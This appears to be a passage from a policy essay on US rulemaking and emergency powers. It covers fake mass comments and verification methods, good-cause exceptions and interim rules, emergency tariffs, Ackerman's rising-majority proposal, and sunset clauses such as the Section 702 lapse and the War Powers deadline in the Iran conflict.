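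That ban covers only fakes made with AI. If CiviClick's denial is true, the ban would not have applied to the South Coast emails even if all of them were forged. Another new law applies whether or not AI is used. Nakano (2026), in *Legislative Update*, explains that California already barred lobbyists from faking public support or writing to officials in real people's names without consent. From January 2027, the new law will extend these rules to those who employ lobbyists. But the rules mainly concern state government decisions, so they may not protect a regional body like the South Coast district.

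Cabaldon's law lets agencies use certain tools to check whether AI produced a submission. According to the committee's analysis, the state law behind those tools covers audio, images and video. The tools may therefore be of little help with an email.

### Checking who is commenting

The South Coast district is considering requiring human verification for every comment. The simplest form is a puzzle meant to block automated programs. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended such puzzles among other measures in 2021, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (2021). These puzzles can exclude some people with disabilities, and current AI agents can probably solve many of them.

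An agency could instead email each commenter and publish the comment only after they confirm it. This would reveal many comments sent in real people's names without their consent, as long as the agency had their real email addresses. It would be less effective against comments from invented people, because a campaign can create email accounts for them.

Checking official identity documents would stop more fakes but would be much worse for privacy and access. A worker might not report a dangerous practice if their employer could learn their name, and an immigrant might not comment on an immigration rule. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group that opposed Cabaldon's bill, points out that people can comment at local meetings in California under an alias. Nader Afzalan, who studies technology and public participation, suggests that an agency could verify people first and then let them comment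 anonymously. That approach helps only if commenters trust the agency to keep their names secret. Asking for a ZIP code is less intrusive, but a campaign can easily make one up.

Agencies do not need to check every comment the same way. They can judge a legal argument without knowing who wrote it. They have more reason to verify identities when a commenter describes personal experience or a campaign presents thousands of names as evidence of public opinion.

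### Grouping and sorting comments

Agencies can group duplicate comments without knowing who sent them. The Administrative Conference advised agencies to welcome a single comment with many signatures in place of thousands of identical ones, according to Next TV's *FCC Gets Federal Direction on Handling Bogus, Mass Comments*. This saves time without rejecting anyone's views. But some people add their own paragraph to a form letter, so software has to separate anything new before it groups the rest. Free Press, an advocacy group, warned in 2021 that agencies must not treat genuine mass comments like fraudulent ones.

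AI can group letters that make the same argument in different words. Some agencies, such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, also use it to label commenters as for or against a proposal. Those labels don't show whether a comment contains a good argument, and they make it easy to count supporters and opponents, which gives fake comments influence. According to SEJ, using AI also carries a legal risk, because agencies must give reasons for their decisions and usually cannot explain how an AI system reached its answer.

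A greater danger to deliberation is that the model misses a rare but important comment. Checking a random sample of its work is unlikely to reveal this. If 10 of 20,000 comments contain crucial evidence and staff read 500 at random, the chance that they see even one of the 10 is about 22%. A better test would mix in 50 comments that staff know to be important and count how many the model flags. If it misses five, staff can estimate that it overlooks roughly 10% of important comments. The model may miss comments in an unusual style or another language more often, so the test should include some of these.

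### Asking a random sample of people

Officials who want to know what the public thinks can ask a random sample. A sample of 1,000 residents would usually come within about 3 percentage points of public opinion, provided that those chosen replied. A campaign cannot add people to the sample by sending more emails. For more deliberation than a poll allows, officials could also bring a smaller group together for several days to question experts on both sides before giving its views.

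Low response rates can distort the results, and organizers may have to pay people or provide childcare so that those with little time can participate. Organizers also need to know who the participants are, though they can keep the names from the public. Most residents would not take part, including a heating engineer who knows why the new equipment will not fit in older apartments. A sample can replace comment counts as a measure of opinion, but agencies still need open comments to learn facts they did not think to ask about.

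| Response | What it helps with | Cost to anonymity | Cost to access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle to block programs | Simple automated filing | Little | Excludes some people with disabilities |
| Email confirmation | Real names used without consent | Commenter gives an address | An extra step |
| Identity documents | False names of both kinds | High | Excludes people without documents or afraid to show them |
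| Grouping duplicates | Staff time | None | Personal additions may disappear |
| AI sorting | Staff time, even if the wording varies | Little | Unusual comments may go unread |
| Random sample | False impressions of opinion | Organizers know the participants | Most people cannot take part |

In October 2026 the Administrative Conference asked the public how agencies should process comments. According to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026), the project covers how agencies receive, publish, analyze and answer comments, including with contractors and AI. The full membership is not due to meet to consider the project until December 2027 or June 2028, and agencies do not have to follow the Conference's recommendations.

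## Good-cause exceptions and emergency powers

Who sent a comment matters only if officials ask for comments before they decide. US agencies can skip that step by citing the good-cause exception, and a president who declares an emergency can often act without publishing a proposal. Both routes exist because waiting sometimes does more harm than good. They also remove delays that faster drafting cannot shorten, so they are especially useful to officials who can draft rules quickly.

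### Three grounds for skipping comments

An agency that cites good cause to skip notice and comment must briefly explain in the published rule why those steps would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. It can also cite good cause to skip the waiting period before the rule takes effect.

Notice and comment is impracticable if it would stop the agency from doing its job in time. Hart-Curran and Kranz cite an example from a 1947 Justice Department manual, in which an air-crash investigation shows that a safety rule must change at once. The procedure is unnecessary if the change is too minor to interest the public, or if the law leaves the agency no choice. It is contrary to the public interest if the delay, or the announcement itself, would cause harm. According to the Congressional Research Service, judges in the oil crisis of the 1970s accepted that announcing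 a price freeze in advance could have set off a rush to raise prices.

Agencies often cite several grounds at once, and judges rarely distinguish "impracticable" from "contrary to the public interest." Judges look for a specific, documented danger and for signs that the agency treated it as urgent. A court let the Federal Aviation Administration skip public comment on helicopter safety rules in Hawaii after seven fatal accidents in nine months. The agency lost another case because it had waited two years to issue its emergency rules.

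Faster drafting should make some claims of good cause harder to defend. In 1984 an appeals court let part of the Agriculture Department skip public comment because three full-time employees had to write a complex set of rules by a tight deadline. With AI, three people might draft such rules in days and have weeks left for comments. A judge or a challenger would have to raise this point, because an agency in a hurry has no reason to.

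### Comments after the rule takes effect

Agencies that cite good cause often issue an interim final rule and invite comments once it is in effect. For changes they expect nobody to oppose, they can use a direct final rule, which the public can stop by objecting before it takes effect.

| | Ordinary rule | Direct final rule | Interim final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public comments on | A proposal | A finished rule not yet in effect | A rule already in effect |
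| What happens after a serious objection | The agency must answer it before finalizing the rule | The agency withdraws the rule and can propose it the usual way | The rule stays in effect unless the agency or a court changes it |
| What happens if the agency does nothing more | No rule | The rule takes effect if nobody has objected | The rule stays in effect |

Inaction favors an interim final rule, because the rule stays in force even if the agency ignores the comments on it. If an agency loses interest in an ordinary proposal, the old law stays in place. Companies may also have spent money complying with the interim rule by the time the agency considers the comments, which gives officials a reason not to change it.

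Agencies that issue a rule without first proposing it often never follow it with another final rule. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) examined 116 major interim final rules that agencies issued without a prior proposal between January 2013 and January 2025. Agencies invited comments on 115 of them and received comments on 109, but never followed 64 with another final rule. When they did, they nearly always documented that they had considered the comments. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) found that agencies that responded to such comments often improved the rules. Comments received after a rule is issued can therefore still improve it, provided the agency has to respond to them.

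In *Little Sisters of the Poor* (2020), the Supreme Court made it easier for agencies to rely on comments collected after an interim rule takes effect. Some lower courts had asked whether the agency kept an open mind after that point. The Court rejected that test and treated a request for comments on an interim rule as equivalent to a request for comments on a proposal, as long as the agency published the same information. This makes sense if comments only supply facts, but less sense if they are meant to reach officials before they commit to a decision.

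### How often agencies skip the proposal

Agencies cited good cause for 82 of the 116 interim rules, or 71%. They said notice and comment would be contrary to the public interest in 75 cases, impracticable in 53 and unnecessary in 13. For most of the other 34, they relied on a different exception or on a law that required them to skip notice and comment. Including 12 direct final rules, agencies issued 128 major rules without a prior proposal.

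More than half of these rules date from 2020 and 2021, when agencies issued 69, compared with ten or fewer in each of the other years. Thirty of the pandemic rules set up a loan program for small businesses, and Congress had told the agency in charge to issue them without notice. Only 33% of the rules that responded to Covid-19 included information on costs and benefits, compared with 93% of the interim rules issued before the public health emergency.

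The 128 rules were about 11% of the 1,177 major rules in the period. This 2026 figure is not directly comparable with GAO's 2012 finding that about 35% of major rules from 2003 to 2010 lacked a proposal, so the difference does not show that agencies cut the practice by two thirds. The 2012 figure includes every major rule without a proposal, while the 2026 figure includes only rules that agencies labelled interim final or direct final and omits any they published simply as final.

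Comparing interim rules alone is fairer. They made up roughly 15% of major rules in the earlier period, according to the Congressional Research Service, and about 10% in the later one. This comparison is still rough because the 2026 report excludes interim rules that followed a proposal.

The newer data also end on the day Trump's second term began. Over the next six months, agencies skipped notice and comment for about 31% of final rules, according to an analysis by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, reported by Hart-Curran and Kranz. That is no higher than the 2012 figures of 35% for major rules and 44% for the rest. The counts may again differ in method, but they are not evidence that agencies skip comment more often than they once did. The stronger complaint about 2025 is that agencies skipped comment for contested decisions.

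### The methane deadlines

In July 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued an interim final rule that gave oil and gas companies more time to meet limits on methane and other pollutants. EPA argued that comments were unnecessary because it was making only small changes to deadlines that companies could not practicably meet.

Environmental groups asked a federal appeals court in August to strike down the interim rule. They argued that the rule was significant because it affected public health, and that an approaching deadline was not an emergency. On 3 December EPA published a final rule that responded to comments and replaced the interim one. The court then dismissed the challenge as moot, because no live dispute remained, without deciding whether EPA had good cause.

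The interim rule had been in place for 125 days. The groups challenged its replacement, but no later ruling can undo the extra methane pollution that companies released in the meantime.

AI would make this sequence easier to repeat. If EPA could sort the comments and write the replacement in 30 days instead of 125, a court would have even less time to rule on the interim version. A quick replacement shortens the time people must live under a rule issued without comment, but it also lets an agency skip comments with little risk that a judge will ever examine its reasons.

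A court can keep the good-cause question open after an agency replaces an interim rule. EPA issued an interim rule on pollution deadlines for iron and steel plants in July and replaced it in December. The court combined the challenges to both rules and heard them together in May 2026, which at least allows it to decide whether EPA had good cause for the interim rule.

In a third case, in July 2025, EPA delayed limits on pollution from coke ovens, which turn coal into fuel for steelmaking, without first asking for comments. It considered the deadlines infeasible. In October it decided that companies would not face significant immediate difficulty and withdrew the delay. In November President Trump exempted the ovens for two years under a law that allows exemptions only when the technology to meet the limits is unavailable and the exemption serves national security. Comments on a proposal might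 have settled whether the deadlines were feasible before EPA took two opposite positions, but they would not have stopped the president from exempting the ovens.

### The administration's legal arguments

In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to use the good-cause exception when repealing rules they consider unlawful. His administration has argued that public comments are unnecessary in these cases because an agency has no choice about an unlawful rule, so no comment could change the outcome.

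This argument is strongest when a court has already struck down the whole rule. Otherwise, the rule's legality is still in question, and outsiders may have useful comments on it. An appeals court made this point in 1982, and in 2025 a Texas court refused to let an agency skip public comment on a new reading of a statute. Even an agency that is right about the law may be able to fix part of a rule instead of repealing all of it. Hart-Curran and Kranz found that few agencies had relied on the argument by June 2026. They also note a recent appeals ruling in which the judges were more forgiving of a thin explanation because they agreed with the agency's new reading.

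Agencies also argue that a presidential order leaves them no choice. In April 2025 the Department of Energy repealed a rule on the flow of water from shower heads a week after Trump told it to, with no comments and no other explanation. Nobody sued, perhaps because almost all shower heads already met the standard. But in December 2025 a Massachusetts court rejected similar reasoning in a more important case, about a halt to federal approvals for wind energy, and held that a presidential order was not a sufficient explanation. If it were, a president could remove the comment period from any rule by telling the agency what to decide.

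Agencies have also stretched the exceptions for particular subjects. In February 2026, the Justice Department used an interim rule to change deportation appeals, claiming the exceptions for internal procedure and foreign affairs. A federal court struck down the parts that would have made many people lose their appeals automatically. The court noted that the government's view of foreign affairs would cover nearly every immigration rule. The government has appealed.

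These decisions show that courts can limit the exceptions, but they usually do so after the rule has taken effect, and only if someone sues. A bill in the last Congress would have dealt with part of the problem by ending an interim rule after 180 days unless the agency had begun the ordinary procedure.

### How a US emergency begins and ends

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president declares an emergency and names the laws that provide the powers to be used. More than a hundred provisions become available this way. The declaration requires neither congressional approval nor a waiting period.

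An emergency declared under the National Emergencies Act lasts a year, but the president can renew it any number of times by publishing a notice. Congress can end it sooner by passing a resolution. At first this needed only a majority in each chamber. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot overrule the executive without giving the president a chance to veto, and Congress changed the Act to match. The president can now veto the resolution, and Congress needs two thirds of each chamber to override the veto. In 2019 Congress voted to end the emergency that Trump had declared to build a wall on the Mexican border, but it could not override his veto.

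An emergency is therefore much easier to continue than to end. One declared over Iran in 1979 is still in force, and more than 40 emergencies were in force when Rozenshtein gave the lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025).

### The emergency tariffs

Tariffs are taxes on imports, and the US Constitution gives Congress the power to set them. In 2025 President Trump instead imposed them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). The Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) explains how the act works. The president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad and declare a national emergency. The president then gains various powers, including the power to "regulate" imports.

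Trump declared one emergency over illegal drugs and another over trade deficits, and imposed tariffs to deal with each. No earlier president had used the Act for tariffs. Trump could also change the rates at will, because he didn't have to wait for a legislature or a comment period. In April 2025 he raised one tariff on Chinese goods from 34% to 84% in less than a week, then to 125% the next day.

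Small businesses and a group of states sued. They won in the lower courts, but those courts paused their rulings during the appeals, so the government kept collecting the tariffs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026). On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held, six to three, that the Act does not authorize tariffs. The Washington Times (2026) reports that collection was to stop at 12:00 a.m. on 24 February.

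| Date | Event | Days since the first tariff |
|---|---|---|
| 4 February 2025 | Tariff on most Chinese goods begins | 0 |
| 5 April 2025 | Tariff of at least 10% on most other imports begins | 60 |
| 28 May 2025 | The trade court rules against the tariffs | 113 |
| 29 August 2025 | An appeals court agrees | 206 |
| 20 February 2026 | The Supreme Court rules | 381 |
| 24 February 2026 | Collection stops | 385 |

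The first tariffs were in effect for 385 days and the worldwide ones for 325. For 272 of those 385 days, or about 70%, a court had already found them unlawful. The pause in enforcing that ruling prolonged the tariffs more than the wait for it did.

One reason for the pause was that the government could refund tariffs it had wrongly collected, but if it had stopped collecting them and the Supreme Court had then upheld them, it might have struggled to recover the missing revenue. In terms of the earlier reservoir example, judges could treat collecting the tariffs as something the government could undo at a cost.

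That cost was large. The first refunds went out around 11 May 2026, and the government had returned about $100 billion by the end of July (Xinhua, *Trump administration hands back 100 billion USD in tariff refunds*, 2026). In November, lawyers for importers asked a court to order automatic repayment to everyone eligible, with $166 billion at stake (Rogelberg, *Despite Trump administration’s efforts to limit tariff refunds*, 2026). Refunds go to importers, some of whom had passed the tariffs on to their customers, so a family that paid more for a washing machine may get nothing. A refund also comes too late for a business that has closed.

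Congress could have acted sooner, but House leaders avoided a vote. The National Emergencies Act gives a committee 15 calendar days to act on a resolution to end an emergency, and the full chamber must vote soon after. In March 2025 the House decided that, for resolutions about the drug emergency, no day left in that year's session would count as a calendar day, so the deadline never arrived. A House majority can redefine a deadline as easily as it can waive the 72 hours for reading a bill.

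After the ruling, Trump announced new tariffs under a 1974 law that allows tariffs of up to 15% for up to 150 days. The Congressional Research Service points out that the government had earlier told a court that this law had no obvious application to trade deficits. The president could still impose tariffs after the ruling, but under a law that limits their rate and duration, which the original law did not.

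The Supreme Court ruled only on which powers an emergency gives the president, not on whether trade deficits were a real emergency. A president can therefore still declare an emergency over a problem that has lasted for decades and use any power the Act does grant. In a separate opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch warned that powers given to the executive "may prove almost impossible for Congress to retrieve", since a president can veto any law that takes them back.

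### Emergency powers in other countries

About nine in ten national constitutions contain emergency provisions. In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt asked whether these provisions help governments cope with disasters. They compared death tolls from natural disasters under different constitutions, adjusting for the disasters' severity. If quick, unchecked action saves lives, fewer people should die where the executive gains more power in an emergency.

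They found instead that more people died where emergency provisions gave the executive greater advantages. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power. They also found more harm to basic human rights where declaring an emergency was easier.

The study counts against the assumption that removing checks on the executive makes a government better at protecting people, but it does not prove that emergency powers cause deaths. Countries that give their executives sweeping powers may also have weaker buildings, poorer hospitals or more corrupt officials, and a statistical comparison can only partly adjust for these differences. Earthquakes and floods also differ from wars and cyberattacks, where secrecy and surprise matter more.

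### Ackerman's rising majorities

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposes that a state of emergency should end unless legislators keep renewing it by larger and larger majorities. His aim is to allow quick action without letting it become permanent.

| Stage | Approval needed | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
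| Declaration | The executive alone | One or two weeks |
| First vote | Simple majority | Two or three months |
| Second vote | 60% | Two months |
| Third vote | 70% | Two months |
| Every later vote | 80% | Two months each |

The proposal reverses the present US rule, under which 34 of 100 senators can keep an emergency going because they can sustain a president's veto. Under Ackerman's final stage, 21 senators could end one. The rising thresholds also make sense because more evidence becomes available over time. In the first week nobody may know how serious an attack was, so it is reasonable to trust the executive. After eight months, a government with a good case should be able to convince most of its opponents.

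If this rule had applied to the worldwide tariffs, the president could have kept them on his own for up to two weeks and for about three more months with a simple majority vote. The first vote requiring 60% would have come in July 2025. Republicans held 53 Senate seats, and in October the Senate voted 51 to 47 to end the emergency behind those tariffs. The tariffs would almost certainly have ended more than seven months before they did, without any court ruling.

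South Africa has a milder version of the rule. A state of emergency ends after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension needs a majority of its members, and later ones need 60%. But when Covid-19 arrived in 2020, the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary law, which let a minister extend it month by month without a vote in parliament. It lasted just over two years. A strict emergency procedure does little to limit a government that can get similar powers under a laxer law.

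### Whether law restrains executives in a crisis

The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule doubt that designs like Ackerman's can work. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they argue that judges and legislators defer to the executive in emergencies, and mostly should. They reason that the executive has better information and can act quickly and in secret, while a judge who intervenes may make a dangerous mistake. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they go further, arguing that law does little to restrain modern presidents at any time. They think presidents are restrained mainly by elections, public opinion and the need to be believed.

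Some evidence suggests that legislators who are frightened, or afraid of being blamed for the next attack, will not use a veto just because the rules give them one. Three days after the September 11 attacks, Congress authorized military force by 98 votes to 0 in the Senate and 420 to 1 in the House. Majorities of that size would be enough at every stage of Ackerman's plan.

However, the tariff case counts against the broader claim. The president cared about the policy and had announced it to the world, yet the government stopped collecting the tariffs four days after losing and began to return the money. If law barely restrained presidents, the government would have had little reason to repay $100 billion. Posner and Vermeule could reply that the tariffs never involved a true crisis, and that the Court acted only a year after they began, when nobody felt in immediate danger. Their reply would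 be fair, and it suggests that law does restrain emergency action, but only after a delay.

If so, Ackerman's plan targets the right period. It leaves the executive in charge during the first days, when Posner and Vermeule's argument is strongest, and tightens the rules in the following months, when fear has faded and information has spread. Its main weakness is that presidents and their allies, who would lose by it, are among those who would have to adopt it.

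### Whether AI could make emergencies permanent

Rozenshtein, a law professor who also wrote the paper on AI and checks and balances with O'Keefe and Winter, argues that AI could lead to constant emergency powers. These powers used to be temporary because wars and other crises ended. But AI helps foreign attackers find weaknesses and strike often, and a constant threat could justify keeping the powers in place. In his example, an attack on the power grid is over in 48 hours, but the government keeps the surveillance system it built in response and uses it as the base for the next system.

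Rozenshtein asserts one premise without showing it, that AI helps attackers more than defenders. Defenders can also use AI to find the same weaknesses and fix them first. He also mentions in his lecture that federal systems already block more than a billion suspicious connection requests a year. Officials treat those as routine. Frequent attacks lead to an emergency only if some succeed on a large scale or a president chooses to treat them as one.

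A president's choice to declare an emergency matters more than the technology, because presidents have stretched the word "emergency" before without needing AI. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) requires an unusual threat, and it is hard to call a threat unusual if it arrives every day. Yet Trump declared trade deficits an emergency in an order that also called them "large and persistent."

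Only some past emergencies have been temporary. Wars have usually ended, but legal states of emergency often do not, and 40 or more are now in force in the United States. Most of them support narrow sanctions on particular countries or groups, which few Americans notice. The new danger with AI is that emergency powers affecting most people, such as monitoring all network traffic, could last as long as those sanctions have.

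Rozenshtein also expects courts to defer to the president, and gave the emergency tariffs as an example of emergency powers in use. Four months later, the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs. That weakens his claim about deference, but the case took about ten months. A court this slow can rule on a surveillance program that outlasts its crisis, but it cannot rule in time to stop a counterattack that AI completes in three minutes. The only useful restraints on such a counterattack are ones that officials build in beforehand, such as limits on what the system may do without human approval.

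Rozenshtein suggests that Congress could make emergencies expire after 30 or 60 days unless renewed, but admits that a president would probably veto such a law. Frequent threats would also be a problem for any such rule, including Ackerman's, because each new attack could justify a new declaration, which starts again at the lowest threshold. Under Ackerman's rule, a president could act alone for two weeks and then for three months with the support of a simple majority, or about 104 days in all. Four such emergencies in a row would last more than a year without ever needing 60% of the votes.

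To prevent this, a legislature could count how long the government has used a power instead of how long each emergency has lasted. If officials had monitored network traffic for 100 days under one declaration, the next declaration would start from day 101 for that power, whatever new attack prompted it. A government facing a new danger could still act at once with powers it had not used recently, but it would need broader agreement to keep using the old ones.

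## Sunset clauses and mandatory review periods

A sunset clause ends a law, agency or program on a set date unless legislators vote to continue it. A legislature can use one to limit how long a government may keep using an emergency power.

### How a sunset reverses the default

The House, the Senate and the president must all agree to repeal an ordinary US law, unless Congress has the votes to override a veto, so any one of them can usually keep it in force by refusing. If the law has a sunset clause, renewing it takes the same agreement, and a refusal by any one of them usually ends it.

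*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen 2007) traces this argument to the First Congress. When members debated a tax on imports, Elbridge Gerry warned that without an end date, the president or a single chamber could block its repeal. Madison also wanted an end date and got one. Justice Gorsuch gave much the same warning about the emergency tariffs more than two centuries later.

The US Constitution also bars Congress from funding the army for more than two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended this limit because it would force Congress to debate the need for an army at least once every two years and vote on it in public. Each debate would give the opposition a chance to warn voters.

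### Learning from a temporary law

Gersen argues that temporary laws help most when legislators know little about a problem. They can act at once and decide again later, when they have more evidence and any panic has faded. Lobbyists also have more reason to be honest if they know they will need the same legislators' votes in three years.

The prospect of a second vote does not always lead interest groups to give Congress complete information. After the September 11 attacks, insurers told Congress that terrorism was a uniquely uninsurable risk and asked for federal support. They rarely mentioned that they had sought similar support for natural disasters. Congress gave them a program that would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it.

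A temporary law can also produce misleading evidence. If a tax break for new machinery lasts two years, companies will rush to buy machines they would have bought in year three, and the tax break will look more effective than it is. A costly safety rule may look less effective than it is, because companies that expect it to expire will put off complying.

Kysar (2011) doubts that sunsets usually give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Fagan and Faure (2012), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars*, reply that this argument is convincing for tax law but does not apply everywhere. Gersen's own examples are mixed. Congress kept extending a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring, but let a tax exclusion for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992.

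### Whether a sunset helps a bad bill pass

Legislators who would reject a permanent law may accept a temporary one. Gersen thinks a temporary law almost certainly takes less political effort to pass the first time. But he has only anecdotal evidence that temporary bills are harder to stop than permanent ones, and he sees no reason to think legislators judge them less well.

How much opponents concede by accepting a sunset depends on the chance of renewal. Suppose a law gives an industry the same benefit every year, and the industry values each year's benefit at a fraction d of the previous year's. If the law lasts n years at a time and legislators renew it with probability r whenever it is due, its value as a share of a permanent law's is

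(1 − dⁿ) / (1 − r·dⁿ).

If d is 0.95 and the term is five years, a law that nobody will renew is worth 23% as much as a permanent one. A law with a 90% chance of renewal each time it expires is worth 75% as much. Opponents who think they have agreed to a five-year trial may therefore have conceded most of what they opposed.

The USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded surveillance, is the usual example of a law with a sunset clause. Congress passed it six weeks after the September 11 attacks and set about half of its powers to expire at the end of 2005. The Senate vote was 98 to 1, so the act would probably have passed without a sunset. In March 2006, after a short extension, Congress renewed most of the expiring powers and made nearly all of those permanent. It kept renewing the few that were still temporary until it let them lapse in 2020.

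### Texas reviews its agencies

Since 1977 Texas has set dates on which most state agencies close unless the legislature passes a bill to continue them. Before each date, the staff of a sunset commission evaluate the agency. The commission, made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, then holds hearings and recommends changes.

The Texas Sunset Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews of agencies and programs.

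| Outcome since 1977 | Number | Share of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Abolished | 42 | 7% |
| Abolished, with functions moved or merged | 54 | 9% |
| Everything else, mostly kept | 507 | 84% |

These figures count reviews, and many agencies have had several, so the share of agencies that Texas has abolished could be higher than 7%. The reviews also matter when an agency survives. The legislature has adopted 80% of the commission's recommendations since 2001, including many that removed licensing requirements. The commission credits itself with $1.1 billion in savings and new revenue, but it has an interest in reporting a high figure.

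Even closing an agency may not end its work. In 2025 the legislature abolished the Texas Lottery Commission by not passing a bill to continue it, but a separate law moved the lottery to another agency and ordered a further review in 2028–29.

Many other states passed sunset laws in the late 1970s, but Gersen reports that such laws soon fell out of favor because the reviews took a lot of work and their benefits were unclear. In *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Quandt summarizes more recent research he co-wrote, which associates agency reviews with fairly consistent economic gains, though the gains vary widely between states. He finds that sunsets work best when expiry is a credible threat and renewal is an active choice.

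### Section 702 comes due

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target. They also collect messages that Americans exchange with those targets, and federal law enforcement can search those messages without a warrant. Congress passed the law in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The 2024 renewal was for only two years, to 20 April 2026.

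Republican leaders in the House first tried to renew the law for five years and then for 18 months, as President Trump wanted. Both votes failed, and on 17 April Congress extended the law to 30 April, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2026). On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191. ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026) reports that the bill increased criminal penalties for abuse and required the FBI to write statements about its searches for Americans' information. The bill did not satisfy members who wanted a warrant requirement.

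The Washington Times (2026) reports that the Senate declined to take up the House bill and passed another short extension on 30 April. The House agreed to it hours before the deadline, by 261 votes to 111. The new deadline was 12 June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026).

Congress seemed to be moving towards a three-year deal to renew Section 702 when Trump picked Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's perceived enemies, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats refused to renew the law while Pulte was in line to oversee it (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). Section 702 expired on 12 June, its first lapse. The expiry date gave legislators a way to respond to the appointment, which they would not have had under a permanent law.

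But the surveillance continued. A court approves the program each year, and the law lets collection go on until that approval runs out. The current approval lasts until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, so collection can continue for nine months after the law expired.

In November, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees were pushing to renew the law before January, when Democrats more likely to reform it will control both chambers. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that supporters wanted to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill. Renewing the law before January would let an outgoing majority decide the question before its successors could, as with Germany's debt brake.

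### Why renewal becomes routine

The people who depend on a temporary law usually care most about renewing it. The officials who use a surveillance power also know the most about it and can point to cases where it helped. According to government figures that McDaniel cites, Section 702 contributes to over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing. Legislators risk being blamed for the next attack if they vote to end such a power, but risk very little by voting for a 45-day extension.

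Deadlines also give legislators leverage over unrelated matters. In 2017 the Texas lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, held up a bill that several agencies, including the medical licensing board, needed to survive, and so helped force a special session on other bills. The more damage an expiry would do, the more leverage it gives and the less likely anyone is to let it happen.

Some designs make it easier to refuse renewal:

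- An independent body reports several months before the date, so that legislators do not rely only on the officials who want the power.
- Legislators must vote on renewal separately from the budget or any other bill they feel they have to pass.
- A short extension is allowed only once, so that Congress cannot postpone the decision every six weeks.
- The power winds down over a fixed period after expiry.

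A wind-down makes expiry a weaker threat but a more credible one. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told McDaniel that the lapse was not a "horrific risk", although he thought Congress was irresponsible to take any risk at all. If all collection had stopped at midnight on 12 June, Congress might well have passed a third extension. But nine months is a long wind-down. Drafters who want a sunset to stop a practice should also limit how long approvals last after the law expires.

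### Waiting periods before an act

A sunset clause lets an action begin but requires agreement for it to continue. A waiting period delays the action, which then usually goes ahead if nobody objects in time. The 60-day delay for major US rules works this way, as do the waiting periods for large mergers and foreign arms sales.

| Act | Usual wait | Who can remove the wait | Who can stop the act |
|---|---|---|---|
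| Major US rule | 60 days | The agency for good cause, or the president in an emergency and some other cases | Congress, subject to a veto |
| Large merger | 30 days | The agencies that review it | A court, at those agencies' request |
| Major arms sale | 30 days, or 15 for NATO members and some other allies | The president, by declaring an emergency | Congress, subject to a veto |

The merger rule is the hardest for the party that wants to move fast to avoid. The companies cannot complete the deal during the wait, and only the reviewing agencies can end the wait early. If the agencies ask for more documents, the wait normally extends until 30 days after both companies have supplied them. If the companies use AI to produce ten million pages in a week, the agencies still have only those 30 days to read them, unless the companies agree to more.

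The government can waive the other two waits itself. In May 2019 the Trump administration declared an emergency over Iran to avoid the wait for 22 arms deals, worth about $8 billion, with Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. Congress passed resolutions against some of the deals, but Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate failed to override him. Congress has never blocked an arms sale by passing such a resolution. The wait gives members time to object and gives the government a reason to negotiate, but it gives Congress little power to stop a determined president.

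### The 60-day clock and the war with Iran

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 sets deadlines that start after the president has acted. A president who sends US forces into hostilities must report it to Congress within 48 hours. After another 60 days, the president must withdraw them unless Congress has authorized the fighting. The president can take up to 30 more days if a safe withdrawal requires it. On paper this is a sunset clause, because the president must withdraw the forces if Congress does nothing.

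The US conflict with Iran began on 28 February 2026 (Zengerle, 2026, *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war, rebuking Trump*). The president's report was due by 2 March, so the 60 days ran out on 1 May. That day Trump argued that the deadline did not apply because hostilities had "terminated", while telling Congress in a letter that the war might be far from over, according to *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* (PBS News, 2026).

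Congress had not authorized the war, so under the War Powers Resolution it should not have had to do anything more to end it. But on 3 June the House voted to end US military action against Iran (Scripps News, *House approves war powers resolution, seeking end of US hostilities against Iran*, 2026). The Senate agreed by 50 votes to 48 on 23 June, 115 days after the war began. Four Republican senators voted for the measure (The Week, *Trump vs Congress*, 2026).

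Both chambers of Congress had passed a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president for signature. Congress had never before used one to order an end to a war (DeCamp, 2026, *In Historic First, Congress Passes Concurrent War Powers Resolution*). Its 2019 measure to end US support for the war in Yemen was a joint resolution, which Trump vetoed.

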